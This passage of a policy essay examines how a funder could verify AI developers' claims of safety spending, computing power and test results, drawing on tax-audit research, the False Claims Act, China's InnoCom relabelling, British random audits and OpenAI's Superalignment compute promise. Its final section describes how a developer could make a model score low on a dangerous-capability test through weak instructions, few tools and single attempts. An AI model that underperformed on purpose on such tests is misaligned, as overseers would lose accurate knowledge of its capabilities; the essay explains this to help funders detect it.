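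### Which claims to examine

In 1979, the economist Robert Townsend analysed a similar problem, called costly state verification. One party to a contract knows something that affects what it owes, such as its profit, and the other can learn it only by paying for an inspection. Suppose a lender agrees to take less when a borrower's profit is low. If the lender never inspects, the borrower will always report a low profit. The lender can prevent this by demanding a fixed payment and inspecting only when the borrower reports too little profit to make it. A borrower who reports a high profit gains nothing by lying, so inspecting that report would waste money.

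A safety credit gives developers a reason to overstate their safety spending, and under a baseline rule overstating pays best just above the baseline. A developer with a $100 million baseline that reports $101 million therefore deserves a closer look than one that reports $150 million after doubling its safety staff. A report of $95 million earns no credit this year but lowers next year's baseline, so a developer that expects no credit has a reason to report too little. The funder should therefore recheck the baseline year when the developer next claims the credit.

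The funder should also choose some claims at random. If it examined only claims within 5 percent of the baseline, developers would learn to report $106 million, since relabelling another few million dollars costs them almost nothing. Townsend himself found that random inspection can be cheaper than inspecting every suspicious report. Suppose a funder has 20 claims and can afford six thorough examinations. It could examine all four claims that fall just above their baselines and draw the other two at random from the remaining 16, giving each of those a one-in-eight chance of examination. The 14 claims not chosen would get a quicker document review.

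This policy works only if the funder keeps to it. When audits deter false claims, auditors mostly examine honest ones and find little wrong, which makes the audits look like a waste of money. Cutting them would make lying profitable again, so the funder should commit in advance to a minimum number of audits.

### Tax penalties and the False Claims Act

American law penalizes a false statement very differently depending on how the government pays the money. A company that underpays its tax through negligence, or by a substantial amount, owes a penalty of 20 percent of the underpayment unless it shows that it had reasonable cause and acted in good faith. A developer that relabelled a coding project as safety research could produce a lawyer's opinion that the project qualified. If the opinion convinced the IRS, the developer would owe no penalty, so it would lose nothing by trying.

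The penalty rises to 75 percent for fraud, but the IRS has to prove fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. An executive who deliberately signs a false return also commits a crime and can go to prison. The formula doesn't include this risk, which may deter an individual more than a penalty deters the company. But prosecutors have to prove that the executive knew the return was false, which is hard when the definition of what qualifies is broad.

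The False Claims Act, which dates from the Civil War, covers false claims for federal money under contracts and grants. A company that knowingly makes a false claim owes three times the government's loss, plus a fixed penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, and the government only has to show that its case is more likely true than not. In 2023, in a case about the prices that pharmacies reported, the Supreme Court held that liability depends on what the company believed when it made the claim. A company that believed its claim was false therefore can't escape liability because its lawyers later find a reasonable reading of the rules that supports the claim.

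When Congress strengthened the Act in 1986, it excluded claims made under the tax code. Suppose the developer in the example says it spent $110 million on safety when it spent $95 million. The exclusion would apply if the developer told the IRS this to claim a $27.5 million credit, but not if it told an agency the same thing to get a grant of the same size with the same baseline.

| | Tax credit | Federal grant or contract |
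|---|---|---|
| Total payment when caught | $33.0m, or $48.1m for fraud | $82.5m plus fixed penalties |
| Who can bring a case | The government | The government or an insider |
| Insider's share of the money recovered | 15–30% | 15–25% if the government takes over the case, 25–30% if it does not |
| Insider's award | $5.0m–$9.9m, or up to $14.4m for fraud | $12.4m–$24.8m |

Whistleblower awards matter because employees know things that an auditor may never find, such as who moved the coding project into the safety budget in December and why. An employee who reports a tax underpayment of more than $2 million is entitled to an award if the IRS acts on the information and collects. But she cannot bring the case herself, and awards often take about a decade. Under the False Claims Act, an employee can sue on the government's behalf and continue even if the Justice Department declines to join.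 A federal judge in Florida held in 2024 that these suits violate the Constitution, although courts elsewhere had long allowed them.

Suppose audits alone have a 5 percent chance of catching the false claim, and an employee independently has a 40 percent chance of reporting and proving it. The combined chance of detection is 43 percent. The false grant claim now loses the developer an expected $8.0 million, which is enough to deter it. The false tax claim still gains the developer an expected $6.8 million with the fraud penalty, and $13.3 million with the 20 percent penalty.

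A legislature that wants the stronger protection could pay developers through grants, or write threefold repayment and private suits into the law that creates the tax credit. New York lets insiders sue over large state tax frauds under its own false claims law. Other rewards fall outside the federal Act. A private donor must rely on its contract or an ordinary fraud suit, and a developer that overstates its safety work to gain liability protection usually isn't asking the government for money.

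Recent AI whistleblower measures protect employees from retaliation but don't pay them for reporting. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects staff who work on the most serious risks when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for these reports. US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would protect a wider range of employees and contractors and entitle anyone who suffered retaliation to reinstatement and double back pay.

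Both measures concern dangers and violations of AI rules more than inflated spending. The California Act would probably not protect an accountant who noticed that the safety budget included a coding product. She would have to rely on the protections against retaliation in the tax code or the False Claims Act.

### How much Chinese companies relabelled

Research tax relief provides the best evidence on how companies respond to rewards for self-reported spending. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied China's InnoCom programme, which taxed qualifying high-technology companies at 15 percent. From 2008, the normal rate was 25 percent. To qualify, a company had to spend at least 6 percent of its revenue on research if it was small, 4 percent if it was medium-sized and 3 percent if it was large.

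A company with revenue of 1 billion yuan and profit of 100 million yuan would save 10 million yuan in tax by raising its reported research spending from 29 million to 30 million yuan, just enough to reach the threshold.

Chen and colleagues examined tax records covering about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011 and found that companies clustered just above the threshold for their own size, and not at the thresholds for other sizes. Large foreign-owned companies had their own tax breaks before 2008 and showed no clustering then. After the government abolished those breaks, they clustered at 3 percent too. This pattern is hard to explain by anything except the tax cut.

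Clustering alone does not show that a company cheated, since it may have done more research to qualify. Chinese accounting places research under administrative expenses, alongside office salaries, travel and equipment, so Chen and colleagues looked for relabelling in those other expenses. A company that hires more researchers has no obvious reason to cut its other administrative expenses at the same time, but these dropped sharply at each threshold. The drop was 0.8 percent of sales for large companies, or about a quarter of the research they needed to qualify, 1.3 percent for medium companies and 1.4 percent for small ones.

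These drops do not measure relabelling directly, because the companies that chose to qualify differed from the others. Chen and colleagues therefore built a model in which each company could do real research, relabel other expenses, or stay out of the programme. When they fitted the model to the data, relabelling made up 24.2 percent of reported research. They acknowledge that other expenses could also have dropped because companies moved real resources into research or began counting research they had previously missed.

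Companies seem to have relabelled real expenses as research more than they invented expenses. China's value-added tax system keeps invoices from both sides of a sale, which makes it difficult to claim for a purchase that never happened. But when a company records an office worker's salary as research spending, the payment is real and no supplier can contradict the claim. Chen and colleagues note that auditors may struggle to identify this relabelling in any one company.

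They also used their model to compare InnoCom with an ordinary credit that pays a percentage of all research spending. The ordinary credit bought real research more cheaply when companies had little incentive to relabel. InnoCom could do better when relabelling was common, because each company had to apply and undergo a special audit, and the government had fewer companies to watch. This supports Townsend's advice to concentrate inspections where lying is profitable.

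### What random audits found in Britain

British companies can claim tax relief for research that seeks an advance in science or technology. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, first estimated that error and fraud made up 3.6 percent of the cost of this relief in 2020–21. After auditing a random sample of 500 claims by small and medium-sized companies, HMRC (2023) raised the estimate to 16.7 percent, or £1.13 billion. For the scheme aimed at these companies, the estimate rose from 5.5 to 24.4 percent.

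| Year | All research relief | Smaller companies' scheme | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 3.6% | 5.5% | Before random audits |
| 2020–21 | 16.7% | 24.4% | First random audits |
| 2021–22 | 17.6% | 25.8% | Second random audits |
| 2022–23 | 9.9% | 14.7% | Revised estimate |
| 2023–24 | 6.4% | 11.1% | Random audits and new methods |
| 2024–25 | 5.3% | 11.0% | Projection |

Little of this looked like deliberate fraud. In the first sample, around half of the claims contained some error, but HMRC found signs of fraud in fewer than one in ten. It rejected a quarter of the claims outright because the company had done no qualifying research, but it saw no specific sign that these companies had meant to deceive. HMRC's caseworkers need evidence of intent before they call a claim fraudulent, so some companies may have hidden their intent well. A US examiner who could not prove intent could likewise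 impose only the 20 percent penalty.

HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024) gives the example of an agent who persuades a small restaurant's owner that developing recipes counts as research, then keeps £1,600 of the £4,000 relief as a fee. HMRC later finds the error, and the restaurant has to repay the full £4,000 with interest.

HMRC responded by increasing the number of people checking research claims from about 100 in 2020–21 to over 500 by 2024. It checked 17 percent of claims in 2023–24, up from 10 percent the year before. From August 2023, it also required every company making a claim to describe its research on an extra form and name a responsible officer and any adviser. Before then, around half of claimants had supplied no extra information.

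The number of claims fell from 83,240 for 2021–22 to 65,690 for 2022–23. The value claimed fell most steeply among claims under £20,000 and in sectors that do little research, such as the arts and hospitality. Therefore, many of the companies that stopped claiming had probably never qualified.

The estimated error rate also fell, but nobody can say how much of the fall the extra audits and documents caused. The government made the smaller companies' scheme less generous in April 2023, which HMRC expected to reduce fraudulent claims. HMRC also changed its method for estimating error. The 9.9 percent figure for 2022–23, reported in the National Audit Office's *HMRC accounts 2024-25 C&AG’s report*, was the first to count only spending from the year itself, according to the tax consultancy ABGI UK's *HMRC Annual Report and Accounts 2024/2025*.

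In its 2025–26 accounts, HMRC gives a range of 3.8 to 11.1 percent around the 6.4 percent estimate for 2023–24 and describes the 5.3 percent figure as illustrative. The government's auditor again qualified his opinion on those accounts because of error and fraud in research relief, according to the National Audit Office's *HM Revenue & Customs 2025-26 accounts*.

Better targeting has not spared honest companies. According to TaxWatch, tribunals have found several times that HMRC wrongly refused legitimate claims. A parliamentary committee complained in 2024 that HMRC was not focusing enough on serious fraud as opposed to honest mistakes. HMRC's checks took an average of 246 days in 2023–24. Waiting that long for a $25 million credit would burden even a developer that had done everything right.

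The British figures also suggest that the deterrence formula overestimates how many companies will cheat. Suppose HMRC checked 17 percent of claims at random, found every error in them and charged a penalty equal to the overclaimed relief. A company would still gain an average of 66p for every pound it overclaimed. HMRC aims its checks at suspicious claims, so crude lies are riskier than this. But if most companies had acted on the formula, HMRC would probably have found far more fraud. Many companies appear to be honest even when cheating would pay, and many of the rest make mistakes that clear rules could prevent.

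### What carries over to AI

The relabelling in China is the closest parallel to what could happen under a safety credit. Like the Chinese manufacturers, an AI developer has many salaries and other costs that it could assign to either of two headings, and no supplier could contradict its choice. If a developer reported $100 million of safety spending and a quarter of it was relabelled, a 25 percent credit would pay about $6 million for spending that was not on safety. This figure is only an illustration, because InnoCom's reward for crossing a threshold was unusually strong and the Chinese authorities enforced corporate tax imperfectly.

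The method that exposed the relabelling compared thousands of companies on either side of a threshold. It would not work for AI, because a dozen developers are too few to form a visible cluster. But an examiner can apply the same reasoning to one company by checking whether its product budget shrank when its safety budget passed the baseline.

The British error rates need careful interpretation because they come mostly from small companies, many with no research staff and some with a persuasive agent. Among claims on more than £1 million of spending, about 75 percent were fully compliant in each of two random samples. For the largest companies, HMRC puts the error rate at about 1.3 percent. HMRC reviews every claim from these companies and gives each one a manager with whom it can settle doubtful points before filing. A funder could do the same for AI developers, which are few and well advised.

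The low error rate among large companies is encouraging, but it includes only errors that HMRC can recognise. HMRC's legal test for research, drawn from an international standard, requires a company to seek an advance in its field and face a scientific or technological uncertainty that a professional could not easily resolve. No comparable test exists for AI safety research. If examiners cannot tell whether a project counts as safety work, they cannot find that a claim is wrong, so a low error rate under a safety credit might only reflect a loose definition.

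New schemes also produce more mistakes. In the second British sample, 64 percent of the money claimed by first-time claimants was non-compliant, compared with 21 percent for companies that had claimed before. In its first year, a safety credit would have only first-time claimants. They would be far larger than the typical British claimant, but neither they nor tax officials would yet know how the rules applied. During that year, the funder could examine every claim, publish examples of what it accepted and rejected, and reserve severe penalties for later years.

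### Would gaming a modest subsidy be irrational?

Arbel accepts that developers could game tax credits in principle, and says that he and Eyal-Cohen designed audits and signed statements with this in mind. But he calls elaborate schemes to divert the money "economically irrational", because the subsidy would be modest and the developer's reputation would be at risk.

The small size of the reward counts in his favour. Executives of a company with $20 billion of revenue will not spend much time on $27.5 million, and the low British error rate for the largest companies suggests that they have either other priorities or good tax departments. Chen and colleagues found in simulations that larger tax cuts attracted companies with stronger motives to relabel, so a smaller reward should attract less gaming.

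But a smaller reward should also attract less safety research. With a 25 percent credit, a new dollar of safety research still costs the developer 75 cents, while relabelling a dollar of existing spending costs almost nothing and brings in 25 cents. A credit large enough to change a research director's plans therefore also gives the tax department a reason to search the company's existing projects for anything that fits a generous definition of safety research.

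The formula can also include Arbel's other argument, about reputation. Let L be the dollar value of the customers, staff and political goodwill a developer loses when a false claim is discovered. Honesty then pays if pd[(1 + f)R + L] is at least R. With the $27.5 million credit, a 20 percent penalty and a 5 percent chance of detection, L has to be at least $517 million. If the funder examines every claim and catches half of the false ones, L has to be at least $22 million. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars might well expect to lose that much if it were publicly found to have faked its safety budget.

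The finding has to be public, though, and tax disputes rarely are. American law keeps tax returns confidential. In Britain, HMRC carried out 9,700 checks on research claims in 2023–24, and of the checks it closed, it settled 89 percent by agreement with the company. Only one case reached a tribunal hearing. Even when a dispute becomes public, the company can describe it as a disagreement over definitions, which will often be true.

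Arbel's own essay describes a case in which reputation was not enough. By his account, OpenAI promised its safety team a fifth of its computing power, but the team later had only 1 or 2 percent. This was a broken promise rather than a false claim made to get a subsidy, but it suggests that a developer may accept some embarrassment over safety when it has a more profitable use for its resources.

Arbel suggests that prestige could fill the gaps left by financial rewards, because a company "cannot consistently fake" the achievements needed to lead a public ranking of safety work. Whether that is true depends on the ranking, since a developer can score higher on many safety benchmarks by training a larger model. Publicizing claims for the credit can do more. As a condition of payment, a funder could require developers to let it publish how much each one claimed, how much it disallowed and why.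 A developer that had counted its coding product as safety spending would then have to explain that publicly.

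## Checking claims about money, staff and computing power

Audits and penalties deter overstatement only if an examiner can recognise it. To check a claim about spending, she can first define what counts as safety work and the total against which the claimed share is measured. She then checks the claim against the developer's accounts, payroll and computing logs. Next, she draws a sample of projects, weighted by value, and a specialist decides what each one was for. Finally, she publishes the result with its margin of error.

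A mistake in the first step makes all the later steps unreliable, and most public disputes about how much AI developers spend on safety have been about the first step.

### Fixing the definition and the total

American accounting rules require a company to report its total research and development expense but not to divide it by purpose, so a developer's accounts need not show how much it spent on safety. The funder therefore has to define safety spending, and the developer has to keep a separate ledger using that definition.

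*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for counting the money and computing power that go into developing a model. They are meant to make the count practical and hard to game without discouraging responsible risk management. For example, if a high total brought legal duties, counting safety tests towards it would give developers a reason to test less. A reward for safety spending instead gives developers a reason to classify other work as safety work, so the funder's definition needs a list of exclusions, such as work on a product's ordinary error rate.

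The total matters just as much when a developer claims that safety received a certain share of its resources. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, distinguishes the computing power a developer uses from what it owns in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), since some developers mainly rent. Suppose a developer owns 50,000 chips, rents another 50,000 and uses 5,000 for safety research. It can report a safety share of 10 percent by counting only the chips it owns, or 5 percent by also counting those it rents.

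### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means computing power, mostly from the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models. OpenAI called the team its chief research bet on the problem but said it expected many other teams to contribute.

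"Secured to date" could mean only the chips OpenAI was already running, or it could include those on order. The schedule was even less clear. One person familiar with the team's work told the journalist Kahn (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024) that the team never learned whether it would get 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

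These readings differ greatly. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023 and its stock of chips then tripled every year. The amounts below are in chip-years (one chip running for a year).

| Reading of the promise | First year | Fourth year | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the July 2023 stock every year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| 5% of that stock every year | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
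| 1% of that stock for three years, then 17% | 1,000 | 17,000 | 20,000 |
| 20% of the current stock every year | 20,000 | 540,000 | 800,000 |

The last reading conflicts with the words "to date", but anyone who hears only the short version, "a fifth of OpenAI's computing power", is likely to understand it that way.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and teams could ask for more in between. The sources said OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. They spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly after resigning in May 2024 that it had sometimes been "struggling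 for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members left.

Later in 2024, OpenAI told a group of US senators that it had always meant the commitment to cover safety work across the company over several years, and that it was still keeping it. It did not say how much it had allocated so far. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team had received only about 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's computing power, on its oldest hardware.

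The two investigations are good evidence that the team got far less than its members expected, but they do not prove that OpenAI broke the promise as written. A share of 1 or 2 percent is consistent with leaving most of the computing until the fourth year, which ends in July 2027. The original announcement also somewhat supports OpenAI's claim that other teams' work counted. An auditor with complete access to the company's records could have measured what the team received and still been unable to say whether OpenAI had kept the promise.

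One clause would have made the promise checkable: "In each quarter from July 2023 to June 2027, the Superalignment team may use at least N chip-hours, measured in H100-equivalents." The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip, and measuring in H100-equivalents prevents a developer from meeting the target with hours on slow, old chips. N would be a fifth of the hours available each quarter from a listed stock of chips. To keep the size of that stock from competitors, OpenAI could have given the list and the number to an auditor in confidence. Since the company already budgeted by quarter, the auditor could have found a shortfall by October 2023.

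The words "may use" also matter, because a promise that the team would use N hours would have encouraged it to run pointless experiments at the end of each quarter. To verify a promise of access, the auditor has to check that the chips were available when the team asked for them, so she needs records of refused requests as well as completed jobs.

### One week at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic published a figure for its safety work that specified the period covered and the total it was a share of. About 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July went to safety work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. In the part of that research driven by AI agents, the share was about 12 percent. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that the safety category included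 alignment, interpretability and evaluations.

Both percentages leave out the computing that Anthropic used to serve customers. If research took two-thirds of a company's computing power, 6 percent of research computing would be 4 percent of the company's total. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that 6 to 12 percent of the company's "computing resources" went to "safety monitoring", which changes both the total used to calculate the percentages and the kind of work they cover.

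A single week can also be unrepresentative. Suppose a developer normally uses 6 units of computing for safety research and 94 for capability research. If half of the capability jobs stop for a week, the safety share rises to 11 percent without any increase in safety work. Nothing suggests that Anthropic chose its week for this reason, and a company that wanted to look good could have emphasized the 12 percent figure instead. But a funder should choose the weeks itself, after they have passed, or demand figures for the whole year.

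Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less computing power than training large models, so a developer that devotes 6 percent of its computing power to safety could be devoting a much larger share of its researchers' time to it. If a funder rewarded developers for the share of computing power they use for safety, they would have a reason to choose experiments that use more of it, even when smaller experiments would teach them as much.

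When Anthropic published the figures, only Anthropic could confirm them. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed outside evaluators, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, to monitor such figures. To confirm the 6 percent, the evaluators would need the records of that week's jobs, including those Anthropic did not classify as safety work.

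### Matching the claim to records

Once the definition is settled, the examiner checks that the developer spent the money, employed the staff and used the computing power it claims. Suppose the developer from the earlier examples divides its claimed $110 million of safety spending into $50 million for salaries and $60 million for computing. The salaries should match named employees on the payroll. At $3 per chip-hour, the computing should match 20 million chip-hours in the logs and the cloud provider's invoices. If the logs for the claimed projects show only 16 million chip-hours, the developer has to explain the other $12 million.

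A developer that owns its chips has no rental invoices for them, so the funder has to set a price per chip-hour. Otherwise, the developer could inflate its claim by charging its own safety team more.

She should also compare the ledgers for capability research and products with the company's accounts. If the ledgers together add up to more than the accounts show, the developer has probably counted some spending twice. These comparisons expose invented spending, but not the kind of relabelling found among Chinese manufacturers.

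Outsiders have tried to count safety staff without company records. A Bloomberg columnist, writing in Mint, asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI how many staff worked on safety, and they declined to say. She commissioned an estimate from Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. The firm found 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy, about 3 percent of the more than 11,000 employees at the four companies.

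Glass.ai looked for relevant staff even among people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", and included fellows on temporary contracts and people who took part in bug bounties. But it could miss anyone whose safety work left no public trace. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimate too low but offered no figures of their own. Anthropic said that safety work was part of all its key teams and that the count of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" the number whose job is to reduce the risks of advanced AI. xAI did not reply.

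Anthropic's objection is reasonable and shows why headcount is a poor basis for a reward. Suppose a developer has 100 full-time safety researchers and 400 engineers who each spend a tenth of their time on safety. It could report 100 people or 500, although the work amounts to 140 full-time jobs. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking how researchers divide their time. An examiner could compare these records with calendars, code and project files from the same weeks, which are harder to invent later.

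Even accurate time records will cover less of the work as AI agents take over more of it. Anthropic says that its model Claude leads 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, and that about 30,000 agents work on its main internal platform at any time. Their work appears in the accounts as spending on computing. Chan and colleagues therefore also propose measuring capital's share of research spending, which would show how far computing had replaced salaries.

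### Logging the computing power

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) give the most detailed plan for checking claims about computing power. They want to slow AI progress by moving computing power away from capability research, so they need a way to confirm that companies have moved it. A funder could use many of the same methods to check a company's claims about its safety work.

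Each company would keep a database of every job on its chips. A research job's entry would record its owner, the type of chip, the hours used, and the code and data. It would also link to the agent that started the job, if there was one, and to any jobs and agents that the job started, because an agent on an approved safety project might launch other work. For jobs that run a finished model, the database would record the model, how much text it processed and whether the company later trained on the results.

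The company would then convert the hours to a common unit, classify the jobs and estimate how many chips stood idle. Every two weeks or so, it would publish the shares with its method and an estimated error rate. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects outside capability research, drawn at random in proportion to their computing power. An outside auditor would verify the disclosure, which would include any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve.

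Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include the disclosure in the safety plans that California's frontier AI law requires, then move it as soon as possible to financial reports or another channel with real liability. They expect that a chief executive would order careful internal checks before signing such figures. They also warn that companies can misreport without intending to deceive, especially when they do work on other companies' machines or describe capability research as something else.

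Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that an auditor therefore has to check both that the computing power she can see was used as the company says and that none is hidden from her. Outside estimates help detect hidden computing power. Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn’t go to frontier AI* converted OpenAI's disclosed data centre power into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips. If a company's logs covered only half of such an estimate, the auditor would have good reason to ask about the rest. But Epoch AI is less certain about Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and no outside estimate is precise enough to reveal a few thousand missing chips.

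### Drawing a sample by value

No specialist can study every job in such a database, so the examiner draws a sample. Suppose the $110 million claim covers 200 projects, and $15 million of it is relabelled, in three projects of $5 million each. If the examiner picks 20 projects at random, with each equally likely to be chosen, she has a 73 percent chance of missing all three.

She does much better by sampling dollars. She draws 20 dollars at random from the $110 million and examines the project each belongs to, so a $5 million project is ten times as likely to come up as a $500,000 one. Each draw has a 15/110 chance, or 13.6 percent, of landing on relabelled money, so the chance that all 20 miss it is (1 − 15/110)²⁰, or about 5 percent.

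This assumes that the examiner recognises a relabelled project whenever she sees one. If she recognises only half of them, each draw has a 6.8 percent chance of exposing the relabelling, and there is about a 24 percent chance that none of the 20 draws exposes it.

That calculation treats each draw as a new chance to recognise the problem, which is roughly right if the $15 million is spread over many small projects. If the money is all in one large project, drawing that project again does not help an examiner who has already misjudged it.

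| Dollars drawn | Chance of finding nothing: she recognises every wrong project | She recognises half, many small projects | She recognises half, one large project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23% | 49% | 62% |
| 20 | 5% | 24% | 53% |
| 30 | 1% | 12% | 51% |
| 60 | under 0.1% | 1% | 50% |

A larger sample soon stops being useful when the relabelled money is in one large project. In that case, the detection rate with 20 draws is 47 percent, close to the 50 percent used in the earlier penalty calculations. To raise the rate, the funder has to improve the examiner's judgement. It should also have her examine every project above a certain size, since a few large projects may make up most of the claim.

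### Deciding what a project was for

Dean and Larsen count computing as capability research if it has any positive effect on capability, even when it also improves safety. This covers experiments to improve algorithms and data, training more capable models, and running models to support either. Training a model to follow instructions would therefore count as capability research. They propose that AI systems and people share the work of classifying computing use, and concede that there are many edge cases.

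Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, explain why a strict line suits a policy of slowing AI. They want a definition that reasonable experts would agree on how to apply. Limiting the activities it covers should slow progress even if companies rename their work to escape it. They would rather count a harmless project as capability research than let a capability project pass as something else. They suggest that regulators could stop exempting narrow safety work if the line proved too hard to apply.

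A funder of safety work cannot drop that category, because that is what it is paying for. The strict line would prevent most relabelling, but it would also exclude some valuable research and might push developers towards projects that are safe to claim. A funder could instead pay in full for projects with no apparent benefit to capability and at a lower rate for mixed ones. Developers would then dispute which projects were mixed, but with less money at stake in each dispute.

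Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use little computing power as negligible. This makes sense for limiting capability research, but not for paying for safety research, because much of that work depends more on thought than on computing power, and a check on computing power alone could miss it entirely.

The specialist should judge a project by the plan its researchers wrote at the start, the code they ran and what the company did with the results. A description written for the funder is weaker evidence. Suppose a project on "reliable agent behaviour" measured only how often a coding assistant finished its tasks, and the product team adopted the result. The specialist would have good grounds to reject the claim that this was safety work, whatever the project's title. The claim would be stronger if the researchers had measured how often the assistant took actions its user had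 forbidden, even if the product also benefited.

The funder can check how clear the definition is by having two specialists classify the same projects separately. If they disagree on 8 of 20 projects, the funder should rewrite the definition before accusing anyone of overstatement. It can also test the specialists by including a few unlabelled projects whose purpose it already knows. The share they classify correctly gives a rough estimate of their recognition rate, which the funder would otherwise have to guess.

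### Publishing the error range

A sample can reveal a problem without showing how large it is. Suppose the specialist rejects the projects behind 3 of the 20 sampled dollars. The best estimate is that 15 percent of the claim, or $16.5 million, is wrong. But the 95 percent confidence interval, a standard range for sampling error, runs from about 3 to 38 percent, or $3.5 million to $42 million.

The examiner cannot tell from this sample whether the error reaches $10 million, at which point the developer would fall back to its baseline and lose the whole credit. With 200 draws and 27 rejections, the range would narrow to about $10–21 million. She could therefore start with 20 draws and take more only if she finds something wrong.

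This range covers only the error from random sampling. If the specialists accept half of the relabelled projects, the estimate will be about half the true figure, no matter how many dollars the examiner samples. She should therefore publish how often the specialists disagreed and how they scored on the known projects next to the range.

Dean and Larsen claim that their scheme could limit error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried hard to evade it. They argue that the basic version would not withstand that pressure, so the figure depends on additional auditing measures. The figure is their estimate for a proposed system, not an error rate from audits of real companies. In the blog version, Larsen and Dean write that they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

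Even if the estimate is right, a 6 percent error may be too large for a safety reward. In Dean and Larsen's example of a disclosure, 64 percent of computing goes to capability research, 4 percent to research that does not advance capability, and 4 percent to classifiers that check for misuse. The rest serves customers or is idle. Dean and Larsen want to verify changes like a cut in capability research from 64 percent to 19 percent, which an error of 6 percentage points would not hide. But that error is larger than the entire share for research that does not advance capability, which is probably what a safety reward would cover. If the error is instead 6 percent of the capability figure, it comes to 3.8 points, almost as much as the safety research.

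In this example, the reported share also depends heavily on what counts as safety work. A developer that included its misuse classifiers would raise its share from 4 to 8 percent without misreporting any jobs.

### What an accurate spending figure leaves out

A developer can report every dollar correctly and still get little safety for the money. The examiner can confirm that a team ran its experiments, but not that they were worth running or that the company would have skipped them without the reward. She also can't tell from the accounts whether managers acted on the team's findings.

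The amount spent is also a poor guide to the result. According to the Bloomberg column in Mint, one person was the main author of Anthropic's "constitution", an 84-page document that sets out how Claude should behave. In a check of spending, that work would look tiny next to a large but uninformative experiment. Despite its shortage of computing power, the Superalignment team published research on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. Kahn's sources said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas, but nobody knows whether a full 20 percent would have made those ideas work.

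Developers also disagree about which safety research is most useful. After Leike resigned, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman described an approach that gave much more weight to testing models under development than to theoretical work on controlling future ones. Both count equally as safety spending, so if OpenAI had moved the Superalignment team's entire budget to such testing, its reported safety spending would not have changed, even though it would have stopped working on the problem for which it made the promise.

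## Checking claims about test results and safeguards

An outsider can sometimes repeat a test, which gives test results an advantage over accounts. Suppose a funder offers a reward to any developer whose model scores below 30 percent on a test of knowledge useful for biological weapons, and a developer reports 20 percent. The model may know little biology, or the developer may have tested it badly. In most tests of ability, a developer wants a high score and helps its model do well. Here a low score earns the money, so the developer gains by giving the model poor instructions, few tools and a single attempt.

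### What a published result must contain

To check the 20 percent, the funder needs six details.

| Detail | What the developer could do if it left this out |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | Test an early version that knew less than the one it released |
| Test set, with any changes | Drop the questions the model answered best |
| Settings: instructions, tools, length limits, active safeguards | Give the model no room to reason |
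| Number of attempts | Count one attempt, although an attacker could make 20 |
| Threshold, with the date it was set | Choose 30 percent after seeing the score |
| Who ran the test, and who paid them | Pass off its own test as an independent one |

In February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a version of its Gemini 3 model that reasons for longer. It scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, which suggested that the updated Deep Think had been a new model. Google also said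 that additional evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch, but its answer didn't give outsiders a way to repeat them.

A threshold has to specify which models it covers. In August 2025, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, according to Gallagher, the company released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. A later xAI model scored 49 percent, just under the limit. One score near a threshold proves nothing, but a funder that sees one should ask how many versions the developer tested.

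### Reporting standards for dangerous-capability tests

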